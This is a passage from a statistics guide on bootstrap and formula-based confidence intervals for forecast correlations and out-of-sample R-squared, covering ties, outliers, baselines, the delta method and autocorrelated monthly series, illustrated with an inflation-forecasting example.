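| 30 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

BCa did better than the percentile interval with 20 or 30 pairs and worse with 40 or more. DelosReyes and Padilla therefore agree with Pustejovsky on the larger samples but not on the smallest. The three simulations used different distributions, and none of them establishes which interval is better below about 30 pairs. Neither is dependable at that size, which matters more than the choice between them.

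Coverage in the Fisher column does not improve with sample size. A larger sample narrows the Fisher interval but does not correct its standard error, which is wrong for skewed data. An earlier simulation, which DelosReyes and Padilla set out to extend, compared 11 interval methods in 920 scenarios, with 10,000 samples in each. The scenarios were made up of 46 combinations of skewness and tail weight, two ways of pairing the variables, true correlations of 0 and 0.5, and five sample sizes from 10 to 160. In the worst scenario, the nominal 95% Fisher interval had 68% coverage. With a true correlation of 0.5, its coverage got worse as the sample size increased.

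The ordinary bootstrap intervals in those 920 scenarios were the shortest, but they contained the true value less than 95% of the time. A more elaborate bootstrap builds a larger population by pairing every forecast with every outcome, then adjusts it to have the observed correlation. The BCa version of this method had coverage above 90% throughout, but its intervals were often too long. Only two kinds of method had coverage close to 95% in every scenario, and both start by replacing the data with ranks. One uses the Spearman correlation with a formula for its standard error. The other converts the ranks into normally distributed scores and applies the Fisher interval to them.

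### What more resamples can and cannot fix

Increasing B from 1,000 to a million removes only the randomness of the resampling. With 1,000 resamples, the number that fall below the ideal 2.5% point varies around 25 by about 5, so the reported lower limit may really be at the 2% or 3% position. With 10,000 resamples, the error in the position shrinks to about 0.16 percentage points, and two runs will give nearly the same limits. This improvement is worth having, and the computation takes seconds for a correlation.

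The other source of error is the sample, and adding resamples doesn't reduce it. Efron and Gong measured both errors in an experiment with 14 normally distributed pairs and a true correlation of 0.5, where the true standard error of r is 0.218. Over 200 trials, the bootstrap estimate of this standard error had a typical error of 0.067 with 128 resamples and 0.064 with 512. With infinitely many, the typical error would have been 0.063, or 29% of the true value. They concluded that adding more resamples would be pointless, though confidence limits need more than standard errors do because they depend on the tails. The standard formula for normal data did better, with a typical error of 0.056, because the data in this experiment were normal.

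Twelve pairs allow more than enough different resamples (1,352,078, ignoring order), but all of them are drawn from the same 12 months.

### Spearman, ties and outliers

The Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so a model can score perfectly on it while badly underestimating every peak. For the month with the highest actual inflation, a forecast of 2.1% counts the same as a forecast of 9%, as long as either would be the model's highest forecast.

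For data without many ties, a formula works well. It is the Fisher interval with a larger standard error:

tanh(atanh(r_s) ± 1.96 × √(1.06/(n − 3)))

This is the version that held up in all 920 scenarios. When the correlation is high, √((1 + r_s²/2)/(n − 3)) is a better standard error, because coverage can drop below 95% with the first formula. The Spearman correlation of the 15 law schools is 0.796, computed from the scores that Efron and Gong list. (*Bootstrap Analysis of Spearman Rank Correlation for Efron Law School Data Set* reports 0.804, which those scores do not reproduce.) The first formula gives an interval of 0.47 to 0.93, and the second gives 0.41 to 0.94.

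Bootstrapping a Spearman correlation involves a complication that Pearson's does not have. A resample almost always contains some pairs twice or more, and the copies are tied with each other, even if the original data had no ties. Three rules keep the calculation correct:

- Rank the values again within each resample, instead of carrying over the ranks from the full sample.
- Give tied values the average of the ranks they occupy.
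- Compute Pearson's r on those ranks. The shortcut formula based on squared rank differences is exact only without ties.

Suppose a resample of four pairs has forecasts of 1, 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes of 2, 2, 1 and 3, where the first two pairs are copies of the same month. The average ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 4 for the forecasts and 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 4 for the outcomes. Pearson's r on these ranks is 0.33, but the shortcut formula, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), wrongly gives 0.40.

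Ties can also occur in the original data, when forecasters use a few categories, such as "below normal", "normal" and "above normal", or when outcomes are rounded. Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, tested BCa and three formula-based intervals on variables with four or five ordered categories. He used 176 conditions, with 25 to 200 pairs and true correlations from 0 to 0.9. He generated 1,000 samples for each condition and drew 2,000 resamples from each sample.

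BCa's coverage was within simulation error of 95% in 90% of the conditions, compared with 56% to 67% for the three formulas. The formulas did worst when the correlation was high and the categories were unevenly filled, and their intervals were usually too narrow in those conditions. BCa's coverage was sometimes erratic at the smallest sample size. Ruscio left out the percentile interval, so his results do not show how much of BCa's advantage comes from its correction and how much from bootstrapping itself.

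*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* also finds that coverage falls for discrete data when samples are small and the correlation is strong. *Completing and studentising Spearman's correlation in the presence of ties* (2025) proposes a rank correlation and a test designed for tied data, but it proves the test valid only for large samples, so the test's validity is not guaranteed with a dozen forecasts.

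No interval helps when nearly all the values are the same. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns that Spearman can mislead when one variable is heavily concentrated at a single value. For example, if a year of monthly disease counts has nine zeros, the ranks separate only the three months with cases from each other and from the rest, and a resample may contain none of those three.

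A single extreme month can make Pearson and Spearman tell different stories. Suppose that in 11 ordinary months a model's forecasts have no relation to the outcomes, so both correlations are 0. In the 12th month both the forecast and the outcome are six standard deviations above their ordinary averages. Pearson's r for the 12 months is then

r = 6²/(6² + 12) = 0.75

while the Spearman correlation is only 0.23, because the extreme month is just one rank above the next. A reader shown only the 0.75 would think the model good in general.

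About 35% of the resamples leave out the extreme month, and their correlations, r*, scatter around 0. In the other resamples, r* is mostly high. A histogram of r* therefore has two humps, and a percentile interval that spans both is not a useful margin of error. The only evidence of forecasting skill in these 12 months is a single peak that the model anticipated. Plotting the histogram takes one line of code and should be routine for samples this small. The four-city disease data need the same check because they peak at the end of the year.

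An outlier can also pull Pearson's r down. Dropping School 1 from the law school data raises the Pearson correlation from 0.776 to 0.893 and the Spearman correlation from 0.796 to 0.877. The Spearman correlation changes less, but it still changes because School 1's two ranks differ by 7 in a sample of only 15 schools.

The right score depends on the claim. For a hospital planning for outbreaks, the peak month matters most, so a rank correlation is unsuitable because it discards the size of the peak. An honest report would then give Pearson's r with and without the peak and state that the sample has only one. Robust correlations are a third option. Li's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for 11 Robust Correlations in the Presence of Outliers* compared 11 of them with Pearson's r and found that three consistently did better when the data had outliers: one based on medians, one on median absolute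 deviations, and one that trims extreme values. They describe the bulk of the data, so they don't help with peaks either.

### Which interval to report

The simulations support different choices for different data. The cut-offs in the table are approximate, but it is reasonable to stop trusting the Fisher interval once skewness reaches about 1 in both variables.

| Data | Interval |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 pairs | No bootstrap. Fisher if normality is plausible, or a permutation test |
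| 10 to 39 pairs, at least one variable roughly normal, no outliers | Fisher, with the percentile interval as a check |
| 10 to 39 pairs, both variables skewed, or an outlier | Spearman with its formula, plus Pearson with and without the outlier |
| 40 or more pairs, both variables skewed, linear relation needed | Percentile; strong skewness needs 100 to 200 pairs |
| Ordered categories, 50 or more pairs | Spearman with BCa |
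| Ordered categories, about 25 pairs | Spearman with BCa, described as approximate |

The basic interval is left out because it did poorly in every simulation that included it. For now, treat the months as independent. If inflation had no spikes that year, the team would report the Fisher interval of 0.04 to 0.87 for model A's correlation of 0.60 over 12 months. It would also run the percentile bootstrap and look at the histogram. If the two intervals differed a lot, the team should find out which month caused the difference before reporting either.

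The hardest part of using the table is knowing which row applies. Twelve observations are too few to estimate skewness well, and estimates from small samples tend to be too small, so data that look symmetric may come from a process with occasional large spikes. A longer history of the outcome, even from years without forecasts, is a better guide than the evaluation sample. The team should also choose the interval before computing it, because the stated coverage no longer holds if it tries all six and reports the one that excludes zero.

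## Defining R-squared for forecasts and computing its interval

If the inflation team reports an R-squared of 0.36 for model A, readers can't tell what it calculated. Three different quantities go by that name:

- The squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, r².
- The R-squared of a regression of outcomes on forecasts, which statistical software prints by default.
- Out-of-sample R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the model's squared errors to a baseline's.

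With one forecast series and an intercept, the regression version equals r² exactly, so both measure skill after recalibration with a straight line. Out-of-sample R-squared uses the raw forecasts:

R² = 1 − Σ(yₜ − fₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − bₜ)²

where bₜ is the baseline's forecast for month t.

Suppose a model's forecast is always too high by two standard deviations of inflation. A constant bias doesn't affect the correlation, so r = 1, but every squared error is four times the variance of inflation. If the baseline is the average outcome, the baseline's mean squared error equals the variance, so out-of-sample R-squared is 1 − 4 = −3. The table adds three other forecasts with a perfect linear relation to the outcomes.

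| Forecast | r² and regression R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Always two standard deviations too high | 1 | −3 |
| Right average, swings half as large as the outcome's | 1 | 0.75 |
| Right average, swings twice as large | 1 | 0 |
| Right average, swings in the wrong direction | 1 | −3 |

Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, split a score of this kind into its sources. With the average outcome as the baseline, the split is

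R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − [(f̄ − ȳ)/s_y]²

where s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes. The second term is the penalty for swings of the wrong size, and the third is the penalty for bias. Model A's correlation is 0.60. If its forecasts vary as much as inflation does and have no bias, its out-of-sample R-squared is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. A bias of half a standard deviation lowers it to −0.05.

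The three quantities agree when a researcher fits an ordinary regression and scores it on the same data, which may be why people treat them as interchangeable. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, shows that they stop agreeing when the model predicts observations left out of the fit, where errors in the estimated coefficients add to the squared errors. Her formula for the expected score uses the number of observations, the number of predictors, the share of variance the predictors explain in the population, and how evenly the predictor values are spread.

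With 24 observations and three evenly spread predictors that explain 36% of the variance in the population, the expected out-of-sample R-squared is about 0.20. If the predictors explained less than 20%, the fitted regression would be expected to forecast worse than the plain average. The formula assumes that observations are independent and left out one at a time, so it is only a rough guide for monthly series.

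### The baseline

The average outcome over the evaluation period is a convenient baseline, but nobody knows it when making the forecasts. It also has the smallest squared error of any constant forecast for that period. With 12 independent, normally distributed monthly outcomes, even a forecaster who always predicted the true long-run average would get an R-squared of −0.11 on average against this baseline.

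The average of the training period is a fairer baseline, and an easier one to beat. If d is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations of the outcomes, the scores are related by

R²(training mean) = 1 − [1 − R²(test mean)] / (1 + d²)

Suppose inflation in the evaluation year averaged one standard deviation above its historical mean. Model A's R-squared of 0.20 against the test mean becomes 1 − 0.80/2 = 0.60 against the training mean, with the same forecasts and outcomes. Much of the 0.60 reflects inflation's move to a new level, which the last published figure would also have shown.

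For many economic series, the last observed value is therefore a harder baseline to beat than the historical mean. If a series is stable and the correlation between the outcome and the last available value is ρ, the last value's mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance, so it beats the historical mean when ρ is above 0.5. A weighted average of the two, with weight ρ on the last value, does better than either unless ρ is 0 or 1. The table shows scores for a model whose mean squared error is half the variance of the outcomes.

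| Correlation with last value | R² against the mean | R² against the last value | R² against the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Meteorologists call these baselines climatology and persistence. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, the advantage of combining them had been known for about 30 years but had little effect on which baseline forecasters chose.

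*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of machine-learning forecasts of inflation, uses the last value as the baseline for R-squared. Every model had a negative R-squared at three months, and the worst scored −0.93. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.51 at six months and 0.63 at twelve, using the data available at the time. The paper treats the six-month score as genuine skill beyond the last value. But the last value becomes a worse baseline at longer horizons. Once it has no relation to the outcome, its mean squared error is twice the variance, and forecasting the long-run mean scores 0.5. A score of 0.51 against the last value alone therefore doesn't show that a model beats the mean.

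Finance has no single convention for defining the R-squared of forecasts. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) compares 487 monthly forecasts with the historical average, once using squared errors and once using absolute errors, and calls both results R-squared. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use zero as the benchmark forecast for 17 US industry portfolios. They argue that the historical mean of returns is so noisy that it often predicts worse than zero.

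That argument is reasonable, but a zero baseline gives a forecast some credit just for predicting the positive average return. If monthly returns average 0.7% with a standard deviation of 5%, a constant forecast of 0.7% has an R-squared of about 0.02. Capponi and colleagues' method scores 0.049, which is low enough to make the constant forecast a useful comparison. They also report results with the sample mean as the baseline in an appendix.

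Changing the baseline can change the size of the R-squared gap between two models scored on the same outcomes, but it can't reverse their ranking, because both scores have the same denominator. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (Roshka, 2026) forecasts 93 quarterly series of economic indicators and company investment. A new method raises R-squared by 0.047 when the baseline is each series' test-year mean, and by 0.067 when it is the training mean.

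Roshka attributes the difference to the denominator, but that would change the gain in the opposite direction. The test-year mean gives a smaller denominator than any other constant, so switching to the training mean should shrink the gain. The two calculations must also differ in some other way. The paper also calls its score equivalent to regressing outcomes on forecasts, which is true only when the forecasts are unbiased and vary by the right amount.

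A reader can answer such questions if the report gives the formula, the baseline, the dates the baseline's average covers and both sums of squared errors. A standard on the Met Office website for verifying long-range forecasts calls for the number of forecast–outcome pairs, the mean squared errors of the forecasts and of climatology, and the terms needed to reconstruct Murphy and Epstein's decomposition, with significance estimates.

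### When the most accurate forecast has the lowest correlation

Correlation and squared error can rank two models in opposite orders. *The Mean Squared Prediction Error Paradox* (Pincheira and Hardy, 2021) uses the term "MSPE paradox" for cases where the forecast with the lowest mean squared prediction error (MSPE) also has the lowest correlation with the outcome.

The cause is easiest to see for forecasts with the right average. If k is the size of a forecast's swings relative to the outcome's (s_f/s_y), Murphy and Epstein's split reduces to

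R² = 2rk − k²

A model with r = 0.6 and k = 1.2 has an R-squared of 0, while one with r = 0.4 and k = 0.4 has an R-squared of 0.16. The second model is more accurate despite its weaker correlation because its forecasts stay closer to the average. A constant forecast of the average also has an R-squared of 0, so it beats any model whose k is more than twice its r. For example, a model with a correlation of 0.3 loses to the constant if the standard deviation of its forecasts is more than 0.6 times that of the outcome.

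Pincheira and Hardy prove that the paradox can't occur if both forecasts are efficient, meaning that their errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the forecasts. Efficient forecasts have k = r and no bias, so R-squared equals r² and the two rankings agree. Many real forecasts are not efficient.

In one of their examples, professional forecasters predicted the Australian dollar six months ahead. The professionals' forecasts had a correlation of 0.083 with the actual changes, while the five statistical forecasts had correlations between −0.051 and zero. But the professionals' typical error was the largest, at 0.043 compared with 0.033 or 0.034 for the statistical forecasts. The professionals' forecasts had the highest correlation for four of the five currencies studied, and the largest or tied-largest error for all five.

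The difference in accuracy is large, but the difference in correlation may be due to chance. Pincheira and Hardy treat the sample values as the true values and give no intervals. With fewer than 400 monthly forecasts, a correlation must exceed about 0.10 to differ significantly from zero, even if the forecasts are independent. Six-month forecasts made every month are not independent, because they overlap. The algebra proves that the paradox is possible, but it is less clear how often it happens in the population rather than in noisy samples.

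Which score to use depends on whether the user can correct the forecasts. The model with r = 0.6 and k = 1.2 would reach an R-squared of 0.36 if someone halved its forecasts' deviations from their mean. The correction has to be estimated from earlier forecasts, because estimating it from the 12 months being scored gives r², which is too high in a small sample. Forecasts with no relation to the outcomes still have an average r² of 1/(n − 1), or 0.09 with 12 independent months.

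A team that will use the raw forecasts should rely on out-of-sample R-squared. In *Correlation Based Tests of Predictability*, Pincheira and Hardy (2022) describe correlation and out-of-sample R-squared as complementary and say that the forecast with the higher correlation is not always preferable.

### Resampling the ratio

The bootstrap for out-of-sample R-squared works like the one for a correlation, except that each month's pair consists of the model's and the baseline's squared errors. In every resample, the team divides the sum of the model's squared errors by the sum of the baseline's and subtracts the result from one.

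Drawing the model's and baseline's errors separately could compare the model's errors from calm months with the baseline's errors from a price spike. If the baseline is the average of the evaluation months, the team has to recalculate that average in each resample. A historical mean or last value from before the evaluation period stays fixed. This again assumes that the months are independent.

Suppose that over 12 months the baseline's squared errors add up to 12 and the model's to 8, so R-squared is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. Inflation jumped in one of those months, which contributes 6 of the baseline's 12 and 1 of the model's 8. Without that month the sums are 6 and 7, and R-squared falls to 1 − 7/6 = −0.17, so the model is less accurate than the baseline over the other 11 months.

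About 35% of the resamples omit the spike, as in the correlation example with one extreme month. The other 11 months in the table are identical, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Times the spike is drawn | Share of resamples | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | −0.17 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.62 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 0.68 or higher |

The percentile interval runs from −0.17 to 0.62. More than a third of the resamples give exactly −0.17, so the lower limit isn't a rare value in the tail. With real data, differences among the other months would spread out each row and usually push the lower limit further down. The interval summarizes how often a resample includes one month, so the team should again report the score with and without that month.

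Hydrologists use forecast R-squared, with mean observed flow as the baseline, under the name Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. In *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021) examined it across a large sample of river catchments and found that its sampling uncertainty is substantial because a few data points can dominate the squared errors.

Averaging the monthly ratios does not solve the problem, because a month in which the baseline is almost exactly right would give a very large ratio and could determine the whole average. In the example, one minus the average of the 12 monthly ratios is −0.08, compared with 0.33 from the sums.

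### Skewness and the missing lower bound

Out-of-sample R-squared can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so its bootstrap distribution usually has a long tail on the negative side. A single large forecast error makes the tail longer. Suppose the squared errors still sum to 12 for the baseline and 8 for the model, but in one calm month the model's squared error was 4 and the baseline's only 0.1. The other months are again identical. R-squared is then 0.66 in resamples that omit the calm month and −0.52 in those that include it three times, and these two values are the limits of the percentile interval. The interval extends 0.85 below the point estimate and 0.33 above it.

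Intervals that assume a symmetric distribution do badly here. One remedy, similar to Fisher's transformation for correlations, is to compute the interval for the logarithm of the error ratio, which has no bounds, and then convert the limits back to R-squared. This keeps the upper limit below 1. The table shows the intervals from four methods for the spike example, using a standard error of 0.27, which the next subsection explains.

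| Method | 95% interval for R² = 0.33 |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | −0.17 to 0.62 |
| Basic bootstrap | 0.05 to 0.83 |
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | −0.20 to 0.87 |
| The same on the logarithm of the ratio | −0.49 to 0.70 |

Only the basic interval excludes zero, because it reflects the long lower tail to the upper side, even though R-squared is negative in 35% of the resamples. The other three intervals include negative values, so they allow for a model that is worse than the baseline, and they differ mainly in how much worse it could be. Twelve months of data with one spike are not enough to determine which is right.

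An interval for r² can't show negative skill. For the forecast that is always two standard deviations too high, r² is 1 in every usable resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 even though the out-of-sample R-squared is −3. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation, so a forecast with a correlation of −1 gets an r² of 1 as well.

Resampled values of r² are never negative, so the lower limit of its percentile interval is nearly always above zero, even for useless forecasts. An r² interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of skill. To test for a linear relation, the team should check whether the interval for r includes zero. Model B's interval for r, −0.17 to 0.81, includes zero, so the matching interval for r² runs from 0 to 0.66.

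### A standard error for out-of-sample R-squared

*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines out-of-sample R-squared by comparing the model's predictions with the average of the training data. The formula is R² = 1 − MSE/MST, where MSE is the model's mean squared error on new observations and MST is the mean squared error from predicting the training average for those same observations. The paper also derives a standard error for R² that shows where the uncertainty comes from.

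The training average is itself an estimate, so its expected squared error on new data is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the outcome, where n is the number of training observations. The model's error has no such formula. Cross-validation estimates it by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

Both errors are uncertain, and so is their ratio. If u and v are the standard errors of MSE and MST as fractions of their values, and ρ is now the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of R-squared is approximately

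(MSE/MST) × √(u² + v² − 2ρuv)

This approximation, known as the delta method, treats the ratio as linear near its estimated value. The correlation matters because both errors are computed from the same outcomes. A volatile sample tends to raise both, so the ratio changes less. If MSE/MST is 2/3 and u and v are both 0.4, the standard error is 0.38 when the two errors are uncorrelated and 0.17 when their correlation is 0.8. Hawinkel and colleagues estimate this correlation by bootstrapping the data or by leaving out one observation at a time.

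The same formula works for finished forecasts, where u, v and ρ come directly from the monthly squared errors. In the spike example, u is 0.05, v is 0.45 and ρ is 1, which gives the standard error of 0.27. Almost all the uncertainty in the model's score comes from the baseline, whose average error depends heavily on the spike month.

The simulations in *The out-of-sample R²* used independent, normally distributed data in two settings:

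- A regression with one predictor and 20 to 100 observations, repeated on 1,000 data sets for each combination of sample size and predictor strength.
- A penalized regression, which shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, with 1,000 predictors, of which at most 10 mattered, and 30 to 100 observations. The researchers repeated this on 100 data sets for each combination.

With one predictor, the delta-method intervals had coverage close to 95% if the correlation ρ came from an ordinary bootstrap or from leaving out observations. The bootstrap intervals, including percentile and BCa, had too little coverage in some settings. When the predictor was useless, every method except BCa had coverage above 95%. The delta-method intervals were generally wider, which partly explains their better coverage.

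With 1,000 predictors, all the intervals were much wider. Percentile and BCa intervals lost coverage as the predictors became stronger, partly because cross-validation overestimated the model's error in those cases. Coverage of the delta-method intervals stayed close to 95%. With only 100 data sets per combination, though, a method with true coverage of 95% could easily have measured coverage of 91% or 99%.

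The researchers also compared ways of combining results from the cross-validation folds, the parts of the data held out in turn. Adding up the errors over all folds before dividing gave an unbiased R-squared in the one-predictor setting. Calculating R-squared within each fold, with the fold's own mean as the baseline, and then averaging gave values that were far too low in small samples, and some of that bias remained at 100 observations. Forecasters who average yearly or quarterly R-squared values have the same problem.

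Using real data, the researchers predicted traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes. For the number of seeds, R-squared was 0.42, with a delta-method interval of 0.03 to 0.82 and a bootstrap interval of 0.21 to 0.63. For the number of leaves, it was 0.19, with a delta-method interval of −0.30 to 0.67 and a bootstrap interval of −0.12 to 0.49. The delta method performed better than the bootstrap, and by its interval the true R-squared for the number of seeds could be almost zero.

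These results favour the delta method when a team has independent data and at least 20 observations. They don't cover a 12-month series with a spike, where a symmetric interval is doubtful and the estimate of v depends on a single value. Hawinkel and colleagues provide their method in the R package oosse. They advise against using it to compare two models for the same outcome, because comparing the squared errors directly avoids the ratio.

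### Matching the interval to the claim

A cross-validated R-squared describes the method of building a model rather than a particular fitted model. The same number can serve as the point estimate for both, but the two can need very different intervals.

*Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The paper studies medical models that researchers score on the same patients they used to fit them. Such scores are too good, and the excess is called optimism. A standard correction refits the model to many bootstrap samples, measures how much better each refitted model does on its own sample than on the original data, and subtracts the average excess from the original score.

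Takano and colleagues compared two ways of computing an interval for the corrected score. The conventional two-stage bootstrap repeats the whole correction in each resample and takes percentiles of the corrected scores. Their nested error bootstrap also repeats the correction, but takes percentiles of the differences between each corrected score and the refitted model's score on the original data. These differences approximate the unknown error in the final model's corrected score.

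They applied both methods to 2,188 heart-attack patients, 135 of whom died within 30 days. One score was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious. It is the equivalent, for probabilities, of the slope in a regression of outcomes on forecasts. For a model with 17 predictors, the two-stage interval was 0.877 to 0.924, which looks like clear evidence of overconfident predictions. The nested interval was 0.755 to 1.053, which is compatible with perfect calibration.

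The two-stage interval is narrow because an ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on the data used to fit it, so only the correction varies between resamples, and it varies very little. The fitted model's true slope on new patients also depends on which patients were in the original sample, and the two-stage bootstrap does not capture this variation.

In simulations, larger samples made the problem worse. With 40 events per predictor, the two-stage intervals for calibration covered the final model's performance only about 15% to 20% of the time. The nested intervals had 93.3% to 95.5% coverage for the calibration slope and intercept. The methods differed much less for the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of probability forecasts, and the differences shrank as samples grew. Out-of-sample R-squared is also based on squared errors, so it is probably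 less affected than the calibration slope, though the study did not test it.

Model A's R-squared needs no optimism correction if the inflation team fitted the model before the 12 months began. If the team reports a cross-validated R-squared instead, Hawinkel and colleagues' interval applies to the method used to build the model.

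## Resampling forecasts that are correlated over time

The inflation team has so far computed its intervals as if the months were independent, but inflation persists from one month to the next, and so does a sensible forecast of it. Six good months in a row may therefore be a single lucky stretch, which the ordinary bootstrap counts as six separate successes.

Drawing months one at a time shuffles them, so the resampled series have no persistence. The resampled correlations therefore vary less than correlations from real stretches of a persistent series, which makes the interval too narrow.

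### Counting the effective months

The effective sample size shows how much too narrow the confidence interval is. Suppose forecasts and outcomes each follow a first-order autoregression, meaning that each month's value is a fixed fraction of the previous month's plus a new shock. This fraction, a for the forecasts and b for the outcomes, equals the correlation between values in neighbouring months (the autocorrelation). Values k months apart then have a correlation of aᵏ for the forecasts and bᵏ for the outcomes.

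With both series standardized, r is roughly the average of the monthly products of forecast and outcome. If the two series are unrelated, products that are k months apart have a correlation of (ab)ᵏ. In a long series this raises the variance of their average by a factor of

1 + 2[ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …] = (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

and the effective sample size is

n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, give a general version for other patterns of dependence, and trace the approach to the statistician M. S. Bartlett in 1935. If ρₖ and γₖ are the autocorrelations of the two series at a gap of k months, the effective sample size is

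n / [1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)ρₖγₖ]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. The result replaces n in the Fisher interval.

For 24 months with a = b = 0.7, ab is 0.49 and the short formula gives 24 × 0.51/1.49, or about 8 effective months. The general version gives 8.7. The table shows how this smaller effective sample affects the interval for a correlation of 0.6.

| Autocorrelation of both series | Effective months out of 24 | 95% interval for r = 0.6 |
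|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.11 to 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 8 | −0.16 to 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | none, because the formula needs more than 3 |

At an autocorrelation of 0.7, the standard error of r is about 1.7 times the ordinary formula's value, so a nominal 95% interval that ignores the dependence covers the true correlation only about 75% of the time, even in a long series. The team would need 70 months of data to have as much information as 24 independent months provide. Its actual 12 months would provide as much as about 4 independent months, and the interval for model A's correlation of 0.60 would run from −0.82 to 0.99.

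The effective sample size depends on the two series' autocorrelations only through their product, ab. If either series has no autocorrelation, the effective sample size is not reduced, however persistent the other series is. In the climate forecasts covering 17 summers, there was almost no dependence between successive years, so little correction was needed.

The formula has two weaknesses at this sample size. First, it assumes that the true correlation is zero, so it is better suited to testing whether there is any relation than to building an interval around 0.6. It also holds for nonzero correlations in one special case, when both series have the same autocorrelation and are related only through shocks that arrive in the same month. Forecasts often lag behind outcomes, and the correct factor is then different.

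Second, the team has to estimate a and b from the same few months, and estimates of autocorrelation from short series are too low on average. With 24 months and a true value of 0.7, the usual estimate averages about 0.57, which would give 12 effective months instead of 8. The general formula also adds up many noisy autocorrelations, which Medrano and colleagues avoid by assuming a smooth shape for them and estimating it from how fast the series change. They tested the method on simulated series of 500 to 2,000 points, so it offers little help with 24 months.

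### Overlapping horizons

Forecasts that look several months ahead are dependent even if the monthly figures are not. Suppose the team forecasts inflation over the next six months and issues a new forecast every month. The outcomes for January to June and for February to July have five months in common. If monthly inflation rates were independent, six-month outcomes that start k months apart would have a correlation of 1 − k/6. If the forecasts are equally persistent, the variance of r rises by a factor of

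(2h² + 1)/(3h)

where h is the horizon in months. For h = 6 the factor is about 4, so 24 such forecasts are worth about 6 independent ones. Keeping only every sixth forecast removes the overlap but leaves just 4, and the result then depends on which month the team starts from.

Out-of-sample R-squared depends on squared errors, so it needs separate treatment. A good one-month-ahead forecast has errors with almost no autocorrelation, even when inflation is persistent, because the forecaster can use last month's error. The errors of a historical-mean baseline are as persistent as inflation. If inflation is normally distributed with an autocorrelation of 0.7, the baseline's squared errors have an autocorrelation of 0.49. The uncertainty in R-squared can therefore come mostly from dependence among the baseline's squared errors, which make up the denominator. At longer horizons the model's errors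 are also dependent, because one unforeseen shock affects the errors of all forecasts made before it for later months.

### Shared trends, seasons and smoothing

Persistence increases the true uncertainty around a correlation. A shared trend is worse because it creates a correlation between series that have nothing else in common. Suppose a forecast and an outcome both rise over 24 months for unrelated reasons, and a straight-line trend explains half the variance of each. Their correlation will be about √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5, which is above the 0.40 needed for a confidence interval from 24 independent observations to exclude zero. Two series that both peak every winter have the same problem.

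No bootstrap removes the correlation that comes from a trend or seasonal pattern shared by forecasts and outcomes. Each resample keeps each forecast paired with its outcome, and both are high in the later months, so the resampled correlations also centre on about 0.5. The remedy is to subtract from both series the trend or seasonal average that a forecaster could have known beforehand, or to use it as the baseline for R-squared.

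Removing a trend can also discard real skill. A climate model's correct prediction of warming should count as skill if the claim is about long-term change, but not if the claim is about distinguishing warm years from cool ones. A trend line fitted to the 12 or 24 months under evaluation will absorb part of what the model predicted correctly, so it is safer to estimate the trend from earlier outcome data.

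Pearce, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions*, compared residents' reports of bad smells around a British landfill with hydrogen sulphide measured nearby over 29 months. The monthly Spearman correlations in two postcode areas were 0.87 and 0.77. After the researchers removed the seasonal cycle, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.78, so a shared seasonal cycle doesn't explain the relation. In areas without their own monitor, the correlations with the nearest monitor came mostly from a single episode in January 2025 that affected every area, and the researchers do not treat them as separate evidence.

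They also built a system that forecasts the daily number of reports from the weather forecast and earlier reports. Its four-day-ahead forecasts correlated slightly less with the number of reports on the day they were meant to predict than with the number on one of the days already on record when the forecast was issued (a difference of −0.061, with an interval of −0.107 to −0.030). This result shows how a forecast that partly repeats the recent past can have a high correlation in a persistent series.

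Smoothing data before correlating them adds serial dependence. In *Robust detection of statistically significant correlations in geophysical timeseries*, Armstrong, Kiem and Kuczera (2021) generated two unrelated series of 100 random values and smoothed each heavily. The correlation between the smoothed series was significantly different from zero under both a block bootstrap designed for dependent data (p = 0.002) and a test based on simulated series with the same persistence (p = 0.008).

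Their own method combines the two. It simulates many pairs of unrelated series with the same persistence as the data, bootstraps each pair, and measures how much each bootstrap distribution overlaps with the one expected under no relation. If the overlap for the real data is unusually small, the correlation is significant. For the smoothed random series, the method gave p = 0.27, correctly finding no significant correlation.

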